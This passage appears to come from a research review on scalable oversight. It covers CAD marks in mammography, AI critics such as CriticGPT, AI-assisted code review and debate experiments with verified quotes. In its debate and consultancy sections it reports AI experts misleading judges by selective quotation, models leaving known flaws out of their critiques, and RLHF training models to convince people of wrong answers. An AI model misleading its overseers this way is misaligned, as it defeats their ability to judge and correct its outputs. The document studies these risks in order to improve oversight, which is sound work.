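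Programmers with these marks left 87.1% of the unmarked code alone, while programmers with no marks left 79.3% of all the code alone. The difference isn't fair evidence that the marks made people neglect the unmarked parts, because the 79.3% includes the faulty tokens that most people changed and the 87.1% excludes most of those.

### Errors outside the marks

The clearest evidence that people miss things outside the marks comes from experiments in which they search images. In 2001 Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens reported a study of 16 military personnel who steered a simulated unmanned aircraft and looked for camouflaged targets. The display marked where some of the targets were. The marks helped people find expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected targets that had higher priority.

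Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues found a similar drawback in breast screening in 2004. Twenty film readers examined 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of them with cancer, using software that marks suspicious areas. The researchers chose the cases so that the software failed on half of the cancers. Another 19 readers saw the same mammograms without the software. The readers with the software found fewer cancers overall, and the gap was largest for cancers it had failed to mark correctly. The two groups took part in separate studies, so some of the gap may come from differences between the readers.

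Real screening sets don't contain so many failures, and a different mix of cases can reverse the overall result. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists reviewed 120 mammograms that screeners had passed as clear, 31 of them from women later diagnosed with cancer. The radiologists picked out 32% of the cancer cases without the software and 42% with it. They also recalled more of the healthy women when using the software, 24% compared with 17%.

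The software marked about half of those cancers, mostly the easier ones. It marked 10 of the 11 that the first reader should have caught, but only 5 of the 20 that showed minimal signs. An unmarked cancer was therefore likely to be faint and to need more careful searching than a marked one.

Marks can draw people away from the rest of an image in at least two ways. First, as Patterson and Kunar (2024) note in *The message matters*, conspicuous marks capture attention, and marks laid over a mammogram also hide some of the tissue. Second, if a tool has marked nearly every problem a reader has seen so far, the reader can reasonably expect an unmarked area to be clean, and searching it will seldom turn anything up. Each time the reader skips an unmarked area and nothing goes wrong, the habit gets stronger. Code reviewers can form the same habit when an AI comments on only some lines.

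Distrusting the marks doesn't protect people from missing what lies outside them. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a 2009 review, cites a study in which radiologists dismissed 97.4% of the software's marks. A reader can check every mark carefully, reject nearly all of them, and still treat the unmarked tissue as cleared.

Readers can find more errors with a tool's marks than without them, even if they neglect the unmarked text. Suppose a report has ten errors and a careful reader finds six unaided. A tool marks eight of the ten. If the reader confirms those eight and searches the rest as carefully as before, they should find about nine. If they look only at the marks, they find eight. Both totals are higher than six, so the tool seems to be working well, but the reader who looks only at the marks no longer finds any errors the tool misses. If the tool marks only five errors, that reader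 finds fewer than they would with no tool.

Studies of highlighted text have mostly not measured what people miss outside the marks. To measure it, researchers would have to plant errors in unmarked passages and compare how many errors people catch with and without marks elsewhere on the page. The study of highlighted reasoning came close, since the field goal that students left out was an unmarked fact that changed the answer. But it recorded only judgements and times, so it can't show whether students skipped that sentence or read it and failed to count the kick.

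### Getting people to search the rest

The best-supported remedy is to have people search before they see the marks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared showing the marks at the same time as the mammogram and showing them only after the person had searched it. Searching first reduced missed cancers overall, with no increase in false alarms. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, US regulators required radiologists to work in this order with digital mammograms, and radiologists were not to disregard a finding just because the software hadn't marked it.

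Letting people decide when to see the marks was less successful, as few people used them when Kunar made them optional. An optional tool avoids the harm from missing marks largely because people rarely use it, which means they also rarely benefit from correct marks.

Patterson and Kunar replaced the marks with a message beside the image saying that a cancer might be present, but not where. Changing how certain the message was affected how well people detected cancer. With a message, people still have to search the whole image, and no marks cover any part of it. But the message is a verdict, so people may over-rely on it instead of on the marks.

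Better highlights also help somewhat. Ramírez and colleagues recommend showing only high-confidence highlights or combining highlights from several sources. In their first experiment, combining several people's highlights gave slightly better group results than plain text on all three tasks. Showing only high-confidence highlights removes misleading ones but leaves more of the text unmarked, which is a problem if readers take unmarked text to be safe.

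Having readers search a document before they see the marks gives up much of the time that highlighting saves. For long documents, it would be quicker to show the marks from the start and also send readers to a few unmarked passages chosen at random. If those passages contain errors, readers learn that unmarked text isn't necessarily correct, and an organisation that counts the errors can estimate how many its tool leaves unmarked.

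## Experiments with AI-written critiques

A highlight only shows readers where to look, while a critique also describes what might be wrong there. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of AI-written critiques of a summary of a news story about the coronavirus in Los Angeles. One critique was that the article never claims the city was using a Navy hospital ship to move people away from infection hotspots, which a reader can check against the article. Another was only "This is inaccurate and should be omitted", which gives the reader nothing to check. A human rater marked the first as helpful and the second as unhelpful.

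Unlike marks on a summary, a critique can also name a fact the summary leaves out. Most of the AI-written critiques in this study concerned omissions.

Accepting a critique means accepting part of a verdict, so experiments need to measure both how many more faults people find with critiques and how many false critiques they accept.

### Where critiques enter training

Developers often train AI models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate or rank a model's outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those ratings. The developers then adjust the first model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings.

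Before a rater rates an answer, an AI critic reads the question and the answer and lists possible faults for the rater to check. This helps only if the critic can find the faults that matter and explain them.

### Flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI used summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. One summary described the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game.

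The critic had learned by imitating critiques that people wrote. In the main experiment, paid labellers listed as many faults as they could in each summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

Labellers listed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw AI-written critiques. The best evidence that these flaws were real comes from summaries that other labellers had made misleading on purpose. The labeller who planted a flaw could judge whether someone else had found it and whether that person's other critiques were valid.

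| Misleading summaries | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The rise in the share of planted flaws that people found, from 27% to 45%, is unlikely to be due to chance, though people with AI-written critiques still missed more than half of the flaws. The share of people's own critiques that were valid barely changed, but they wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

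The critiques also lowered people's overall ratings. Labellers working alone found faults in 54% of the summaries written by the model and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With critiques, they found faults in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9.

Nobody knows whether the lower ratings were more accurate, because there was no agreed correct rating to compare them with. The critic had to produce a critique even when a summary was perfect, and the largest increase was in minor faults. Someone who has just read eight complaints might well give a lower score even if most were trivial.

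The critic estimated how helpful each critique was, but its estimates did not reliably separate serious faults from trivial ones. In one sample, it gave 0.73 to the complaint that "principals" should be "principles". It gave 0.78 to the complaint about the summary's false claim regarding the Navy ship.

Longer lists of critiques helped people find more faults without taking more time. In an earlier trial, labellers found 0.74 faults per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in all three conditions.

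Saunders and colleagues also tried adding quotes to the critiques. When a labeller clicked on a critique, the software highlighted supporting passages chosen by the model. The quotes didn't help labellers find more faults, but they saved them a little under a minute. Simply highlighting phrases that appeared in both the critique and the text saved almost as much time. The experiment only tested quotes added to critiques, so it can't show how people would do with quotes alone.

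The critiques were less helpful to people who had to choose the better of two summaries. Saunders and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each choice with the combined view of five unaided people. Critiques written by people improved accuracy, but the model's critiques improved it only slightly, possibly by chance.

### The gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it

A model might reliably score bad answers lower than good ones and still fail to name a flaw that a person would agree is there. In those cases, its verdict would give the overseer information that its critique could not.

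To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question and compared three ways of choosing between them:

- Generation: pick one at random, which gives the average quality of the model's answers.
- Discrimination: pick the one the model scores as less likely to contain a flaw.
- Critique: have the model criticise both answers, and pick the one whose critique a person judges less serious, counting invalid critiques as least serious.

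Suppose a model produces 100 pairs, each with one good answer and one bad one. Random choice finds the good answer 50 times. If discrimination finds it 75 times and critique 65 times, the *discriminator-critique gap* is 10 points.

For summaries, the gap was positive and did not shrink as models got larger. It was also positive for a type of logic puzzle, but negative for adding six-digit numbers and for multiple-choice reading questions. The gap can be negative because a person (or a program, in the arithmetic and logic tasks) throws out the model's invalid critiques, while nobody checks its scores. Letting people see eight critiques of each summary narrowed the gap but did not seem to close it.

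Saunders and colleagues concluded that the models probably had relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques. But some of the gap may come from clues that would be useless to an overseer. The researchers suggest that a model might recognise the writing style of a labeller who tends to write poor summaries. It would then often judge that labeller's work correctly without finding a particular mistake. An overseer told only that a summary is "probably flawed" can't know whether the model detected an error or recognised a style, but could still use the verdict to decide which summaries to check more closely.

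Critics can also find flaws that a verdict misses. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to classify programs by whether someone had planted a bug in them. In the 10% of cases where their largest classifier was most confidently wrong, AI critics still found the bug about 54% of the time. An overseer who reads critiques only when the verdict is "flawed" would therefore miss some of the bugs the critic could have found.

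### A critic trained on planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. They faced the problem that raters often can't tell which of two critiques is better. A rater may not know whether a complaint about an obscure library function is right, and both critiques may have missed a more serious problem.

The researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors were also asked to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. Each contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered program, already knowing one bug that a good critique should mention. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored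 highly.

CriticGPT's critiques quote pieces of the code and attach a comment to each. In one example, ChatGPT's code was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT quoted the check and warned that users could get round it with a similarly named folder. A programmer can confirm this by trying a path such as "/safedir-old/notes.txt", which starts with "/safedir" but is in a different folder. CriticGPT also criticized the program for opening files only for reading, and overstated how serious that was.

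Contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them. On programs with naturally occurring bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time, with ties counted as half. On programs with planted bugs, they preferred AI critiques more than 80% of the time, but CriticGPT had been trained mostly on bugs of that kind. A human rater had already caught each of the natural bugs, so bugs that people usually miss were under-represented.

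The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. Even so, they made fewer comments than the AI critics and sometimes didn't know the libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues thought other people could surely do better than the AI critics.

CriticGPT's main weakness was that it reported many more *hallucinated bugs*, faults that did not exist, than the human reviewers did. For example, one of its comments described a nonexistent problem in encryption code that looked sound. It also made trivial complaints more often.

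Contractors who worked with CriticGPT started from its critique, could keep, delete, edit or add comments, and removed some of these false claims. Their critiques covered the serious problems about as well as CriticGPT's own, and much better than those of contractors working without it. They contained fewer hallucinated bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those of the unaided contractors.

The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. This mainly removed reports of faults that did not exist and did little to catch real faults that CriticGPT had missed.

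### Finding bugs and judging code

CriticGPT also found problems in work that people had approved. McAleese and colleagues ran it on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said it had found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

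The comparison probably overstates the benefit. CriticGPT had picked out the answers in the first group, so they may have been worse to begin with, and some contractors may have accepted wrong critiques. Three quarters of CriticGPT's complaints did not reveal a serious problem.

In a more direct test of judgement, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed all its tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to say which was which and could not run the code. Showing them an AI critique of each solution did not significantly improve their choices.

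McAleese and colleagues suspected that their setup put the critic at a disadvantage. They had generated many solutions to each problem to find pairs that people couldn't easily tell apart, but the critic got only one attempt at each solution and couldn't spot the bugs. As in the earlier study with pairs of summaries, AI critiques helped people list more faults but did not clearly help them choose the better of two outputs.

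Neither study tested whether training on ratings made with critiques produces a better model. McAleese and colleagues considered this experiment ideal but too expensive. They also warned that critics could give all the raters the same bias, which might do more harm in training than the scattered mistakes raters make without critics.

### Missed bugs and invented bugs

The longer CriticGPT's critiques were, the more real bugs they caught and the more false ones they contained. McAleese and colleagues built a search method that lets the operator choose the balance without retraining the critic:

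1. The software makes the critic start by quoting part of the code, then generates four versions of the quote and comment.
2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the software keeps the best two.
3. The critic extends each of these with another quote and comment, again in four versions. After four rounds, there are 28 candidate critiques.
4. The software picks the candidate with the highest value of

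   reward score + *b* × number of quotes,

   where *b* is a bonus for length that the operator sets.

Suppose a critique with two quotes has a reward score of 2.0 and one with five quotes has a score of 1.4. If *b* is 0.1, the critique with two quotes has the higher total, 2.2 to 1.9. If *b* is 0.3, the one with five quotes does, 2.9 to 2.6.

McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help raters most, but they found that contractors working with CriticGPT achieved a better balance than CriticGPT alone did at any setting tested.

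Two standard measures make the burden of false alarms easier to see. *Precision* is the share of reported faults that are real, and *recall* is the share of real faults that the critic reports. In a made-up example, a program has ten bugs, and a reviewer needs five minutes to check each comment.

| | Cautious critic | Thorough critic |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 8 | 20 |
| Real bugs among them | 6 | 8 |
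| Precision | 75% | 40% |
| Recall | 60% | 80% |
| Minutes to check every comment | 40 | 100 |
| Minutes spent on false alarms | 10 | 60 |

The thorough critic finds two more bugs, but the reviewer has to check 12 more comments. The reviewer spends half an hour on each extra bug, compared with under seven minutes on each bug the cautious critic finds. The extra time may be worthwhile for software that runs a pacemaker but probably not for a script that renames photos.

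Reviewers also make mistakes when they check. Suppose this one accepts 90% of the real bugs and 20% of the invented ones. With the cautious critic, the final review contains 5.4 real bugs and 0.4 invented ones on average. With the thorough critic, it contains 7.2 real bugs and 2.4 invented ones, and someone may change working code to fix a bug that never existed. If the reviewer gets tired and accepts everything from the thorough critic, the review contains 12 invented bugs.

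A precision of 40% is plausible. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews with those of human reviewers on 179 proposed code changes. ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions that the human reviewers had made. It also raised many issues that they had not, and about 40% of these were meaningful.

Precision also depends on how often the work is faulty. CriticGPT's main tests used programs known to contain bugs. If only one program in ten has a serious bug and the critic raises two false alarms per program, a reviewer has to check 20 false alarms for every program that needs fixing.

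### Reviewers who start from an AI's review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how starting from a complete AI-written review affects a human reviewer. The researchers planted 48 faults, ranging from duplicated code to errors in logic, in 12 small programs. Twenty-nine experienced developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions.

Developers worked alone in one condition, started from a review by GPT-4 in another, and started from a review that correctly listed every planted fault in the last. The researchers wrote that last review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers it was automated.

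| | No review provided | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Minutes per review (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more issues but no more of the planted faults. The planted faults were also more serious. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and their ratings averaged 2.2 for the planted faults, 1.8 for the other issues people had found, and 1.6 for GPT-4's other issues. GPT-4 missed a serious fault in one program, which converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

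GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers who were given them found 50%, so they added few of their own. They would have found about 71% if they had searched as well as the developers working alone and if GPT-4's misses had been unrelated to theirs. So either GPT-4 mostly caught faults that they would have found anyway, or its reviews made them search the rest of the code less carefully.

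The locations of the developers' comments suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. For one program, three developers working alone found eight issues in places where only one of them commented. Three developers who had GPT-4's review found only three such issues. This resembles the neglect of unmarked areas in studies of highlighting. It also means a second reviewer adds less when both start from the same AI review.

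The developers still did some searching themselves, though. They kept about 7 of the 9 issues in GPT-4's average review and reported nearly 12 in total, so they must have added almost 5 of their own. Most of the issues they added weren't planted faults.

Developers took longer on average with either kind of review than without one, though the differences could be due to chance. They had to read and understand even an entirely correct review and check it against the code. Developers were about equally confident in all three conditions.

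With only 24 reviews per condition, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The estimated effect of GPT-4's review on finding planted faults was almost zero, but a rough 95% interval runs from halving the odds of finding a fault to doubling them. Tufano and colleagues did not plant false comments in the reviews, so their experiment can't show how often developers would accept one. They recommended showing the AI's review only after the person has finished, the same order that worked for marks on mammograms.

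### Newer critics

The models in these experiments date from 2022 to 2024, so their rates of missed and invented faults are a poor guide to those of current critics. Few studies seem to have tested whether people judge better with newer models. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites a controlled experiment with the same findings as that of Tufano and colleagues when it warns against trusting AI code reviews too much.

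Some newer work measures people's preferences rather than the problems they catch. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar. One version of a tool showed developers an AI review at the start, and another let them ask for help when they wanted it. Developers generally preferred to see the review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Tufano and colleagues recommended the opposite order, so the design people prefer may not be the one that best protects their judgement.

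*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether people notice when an AI evaluator is wrong. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught more of the false positives (51%) than of the false negatives (40%). Similarly, the contractors working with CriticGPT were better at removing false claims than at supplying missing ones.

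The experts often noticed an error without changing their own ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. An organisation that records only final ratings would therefore lose much of what its experts noticed.

Shi and colleagues used newer models but tested candidate answers and filled-in subtasks, not critiques. On detailed plans that would have led an AI agent to do something unsafe, people were right 89.7% of the time unaided, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with filled-in subtasks. A critique that named the dangerous step might have worked better, since a person could check that step directly.

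Newer critics can still miss important flaws. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared two versions of a proposed machine-learning experiment, one of which contained a planted flaw. They often failed to identify the sound version, and their choices depended partly on which one they saw first. They also favoured proposals with specific, conventional details, even when those details contained the flaw. No people took part in the study, but a critic with these biases would give a human reviewer little help in spotting a flaw that looks like good practice.

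Other researchers now use AI critics mainly to produce training rewards. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one AI proposes a solution and another may criticise it or agree with it. The critic that Saunders and colleagues built had to find a fault in every summary, so the existence of a critique did not show whether the summary was flawed. When a critic can agree, its decision to object is informative, but it is also a verdict on the whole answer.

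## Debate experiments in which judges see verified quotes

When an AI critic invents a fault, the reviewer usually has to find that out alone. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to point it out.

The best-known debate experiments use a reading test. A judge must choose between two answers to a question about a story but can't read the story. Experts who can read it argue for the answers and support their arguments with short quotes. Software verifies the quotes but nothing else the experts write. The hidden story stands in for information that an AI system has but its overseer doesn't.

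The verified quotes and the opposing debater each give a judge in this position some protection. Other experiments provide only one of the two, which helps show how much each one protects the judge.

### An assistant that quotes in its own support

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answers a question and supports the answer with a quote from a web page. The model writes its answer first, then the quote. While it writes the quote, the software lets it produce only text that matches a passage on the page word for word, so it can't misquote.

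Paid raters checked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote supported it, which it did only if it convinced them that the whole answer was true. The raters and the reward model trained on their preferences were given the answer and the quote but not the rest of the page. GopherCite then generated up to 64 responses to a question and displayed the one that the reward model scored highest.

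Raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers to 115 short factual questions both plausible and supported, compared with 67% of its answers to 121 questions that called for an explanation. These figures rose to about 90% and 80% when GopherCite declined to answer the 30% of questions it scored lowest on.

A supported answer can still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative when compared with reference answers. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and cited a genuine quote from an accurate page about the company's slogan.

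Menick and colleagues thought the format was partly to blame. An assistant can only support a true answer if it finds a page to quote, and there may be no page stating that an energy drink can't make wings grow. GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, because someone had written an article debunking the 10% myth. Other true claims can't be supported by a short quote. To support the claim that no US president was an AI researcher, an assistant would have to list every president's occupations.

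GopherCite also could not show readers evidence against its answer. A quote from one study may convince someone who doesn't know that several later studies failed to replicate it. This is the theoretical problem of selective disclosure occurring in a working system. Picking the best-scoring of 64 responses could make it worse by favouring whatever looks most convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training on human approval can make a model better at persuading people that its wrong answers are right.

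Quotes can sway people even without an argument. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) trained models to pick the sentences in a passage that best supported an assigned answer. The chosen sentences made that answer seem more plausible to people. But people could also use sentences chosen this way to answer questions correctly after seeing only about 20% of the passage.

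### Quotes for both answers

Menick and colleagues suggested adding an opponent who could quote evidence against the answer. The same year, researchers at New York University tested whether people benefit from seeing both sides.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for answers to questions about stories, most of them science fiction. Half of the arguments were for wrong answers. Each argument came with one to three quotes of up to 250 characters.

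The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question to choose between two answers. They could look through the story, but it was about 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. In one condition, they had only the story. In another, they also had the quotes for both answers and could click on a quote to see it in context. In the last, they had the story, the quotes and the arguments.

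Parrish and colleagues report judges' accuracy on three sets of questions, each with a different method for choosing the wrong answer. Quotes improved accuracy, but adding arguments to the quotes did not improve it further. Across the three sets, accuracy was 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, 72.3% to 74.0% with quotes, and 67.7% to 71.7% with quotes and arguments.

The condition with quotes but no arguments comes close to an assistant that only points to evidence. Judges saw quotes for both answers and could tell which answer each quote was meant to support, but nothing indicated which answer was right. Still, each extra quote for an answer made judges 2.8 percentage points more likely to choose it, so a writer could sway them slightly just by quoting more.

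Arguments may have failed to help because neither writer could respond to the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also used 16 judges who had done well in a trial and gave them up to five minutes per judgement.

One question was about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer was to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Writers for both answers quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine pleads that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The line is consistent with either answer. The rebuttal to the wrong answer was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This is a good reason to reject that answer, but a quote can't prove that something is missing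 from the story.

Even so, the rebuttals made no clear difference:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, quotes only | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| First round, quotes and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| After rebuttals, quotes only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| After rebuttals, quotes and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

Judges who saw arguments were also confidently wrong somewhat more often, though this could be due to chance. The difference disappeared when Parrish and colleagues changed the scoring so that declining to answer was the better choice unless a judge was at least 75% sure.

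### Judges who can't read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judges saw only the parts of the story that the experts quoted. Judges who can skim the story may have less need for an opposing expert.

The 19 participants took turns as experts and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and six were members of the research team. The questions were hard, and nobody could answer them from just a sentence or two of the story.

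In a debate, each expert could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotes. The judge could ask questions. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, then decided whether to continue. In a consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was correct half the time. The consultant had twice the space, so the judge could read as much text and as many quotes per round as in a debate.

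The judge's score was

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued.

A judge who continued twice would score −0.42 if they ended up 80% sure of the right answer and −2.42 if they ended up 80% sure of the wrong one. A judge who stopped immediately and gave each answer 50% would score −1.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
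|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge chose the right answer | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
| Rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quoted characters per round, out of 500 | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |

With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The average score in human consultancies was worse than a judge would get by stopping immediately and giving each answer 50%. This is partly because the scoring penalizes extra rounds, but it also heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

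Judges in consultancies did worse than judges in debates, even though they saw more verified text. Consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, while debaters revealed 3.5%. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the mistakes in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The quotes these judges saw were genuine but didn't include the ones that would have settled the question. The exact percentage is uncertain because it is based on only about 25 mistakes.

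Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much less deceptive, with judges right in 87% of consultancies where it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of those where it argued for the right one, perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to notice. This helps explain why debate had no advantage with GPT-4, since an opponent adds little if the judge can already detect the lie.

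GPT-4 also quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human experts, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was material it had already used. Judges complained that they had trouble getting it to provide more.

The difference between human debate and human consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison wasn't fully controlled. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy condition until June, and the group of participants changed in between.

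### More persuasive AI experts

By the following year, AI debaters had become good enough for debate to make a difference. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to argue about the same kind of story. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one it rated most persuasive.

Each session had three rounds and a 900-word limit. The software labelled each quote "verified" or "unverified", and judges were supposed to trust only the verified ones. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. Judges who could question the experts during the debate did as well as those who only read a finished transcript.

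People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%, but on a separate test of 24 questions. The 28-point gap between them and the debate judges is therefore only a rough estimate of how much debate helps. The gap between debate and consultancy is more reliable because both conditions used the same questions.

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts for all 161 wrong judgements. A mistake could have several causes, and these were the most informative:

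| Cause | Share of consultancy mistakes | Share of debate mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from the dishonest consultant | 74% | – |
| Honest expert chose poor quotes | 13% | 67% |
| Right answer was hard to show with quotes | 5% | 26% |
| Right answer required large inferences beyond the text | 4% | 14% |
| Judge misread the session or overlooked key evidence | 11% | 25% |

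GPT-4-Turbo was better than GPT-4 at misleading judges through selective quotation. It often quoted passages that seemed to support a wrong answer and avoided those that would refute it. When judges asked for contrary evidence and got none, they couldn't tell whether an honest consultant had none to show or a dishonest one was hiding it.

An opponent can supply the missing passage only if it finds it. In most of the debate mistakes, the honest debater overlooked a better quote or repeated an earlier one. About a quarter of the mistakes involved a correct answer that was hard to support with any quote, as in the GopherCite energy drink example. Verified quotes favour answers that a sentence or two can support, which may not include the correct one.

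Judges' confidence in debates could help an organisation decide which judgements to keep. In the debates without questions, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgements, and 94% of those confident judgements were right.

### What the quotes add and what the opponent adds

Moving from a consultancy to a debate adds both quotes that support the other answer and arguments against the first expert's claims. The main experiments on hidden stories can't separate the effects of the two because the opponent always supplied both.

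The results from Parrish and colleagues suggest that the quotes matter more than the arguments. Their judges with quotes already had evidence for both answers, and adding the arguments didn't help. This makes their null result easier to reconcile with the gains from debate in later studies, where the comparison group heard from only one side. The mistakes judges made in consultancies also suggest this, since most happened because the judges never saw the passage they needed.

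In an appendix, Khan and colleagues tested this more directly by running debates and consultancies in which the experts could give only quotes, only arguments, or both. The judge did best with quotes alone and worst with arguments alone. Without the quote system, an expert arguing for a wrong answer could lie more easily. Adding arguments to quotes helped dishonest experts more than honest ones. An expert can use an argument to suggest a false reading of a verified quote, for example that the ship's "masters" are bounty hunters.

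But the judge in that test was GPT-4-Turbo, not a person. The nearest human evidence is a survey in which 13 of 16 judges said they relied mostly on quotes. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their human experiments because they thought arguments and quotes together read more naturally. Parrish and colleagues had people choose between answers before they could see the story, some using quotes alone and others using quotes and arguments. But this was only a trial for choosing judges and setting a time limit. A full experiment with the same comparison would show how much an opponent's arguments help judges who already have the quotes.

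Arguments probably do add something when the opponent is skilled. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges give more weight to a claim when the opponent could have refuted it but didn't. This could explain how human debaters got better results than consultants while using fewer quotes. Judges can also use a claim that no quote can prove, such as that a story never mentions bounty hunters, because the opponent would need only one quote to disprove it if it were false.

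This works only if the opponent responds and the judge waits for the response. In 46% of the human-debate mistakes that Michael and colleagues examined, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed. In 25%, the judge ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other.

### Claims about the real world

Overseers often start with an opinion, unlike judges of an unfamiliar story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from one or two copies of GPT-4o. The copies cited sources the researchers had given them.

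Final accuracy was 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues also report how judges did when the consultant was right or wrong, and when it agreed or disagreed with the judge's first answer. Combining those groups gives a clearer picture of over-reliance:

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
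| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

Judges' accuracy fell by 24 percentage points when a consultant argued for the wrong answer, slightly more than it rose when a consultant argued for the right one. Debate raised accuracy by less than that, but it didn't expose judges to a one-sided case for the wrong answer.

If these rates held for consultants of any accuracy, a consultant would need to be right about 70% of the time to match debate's overall accuracy. That is close to the thresholds at which verdicts overtook evidence in the two fact-checking studies. A similar calculation for the human experts in the hidden-story experiment gives a threshold of roughly 86%. But the consultant was wrong about half the time in both experiments, and people would probably trust a more reliable one more and catch an even smaller share of its mistakes.

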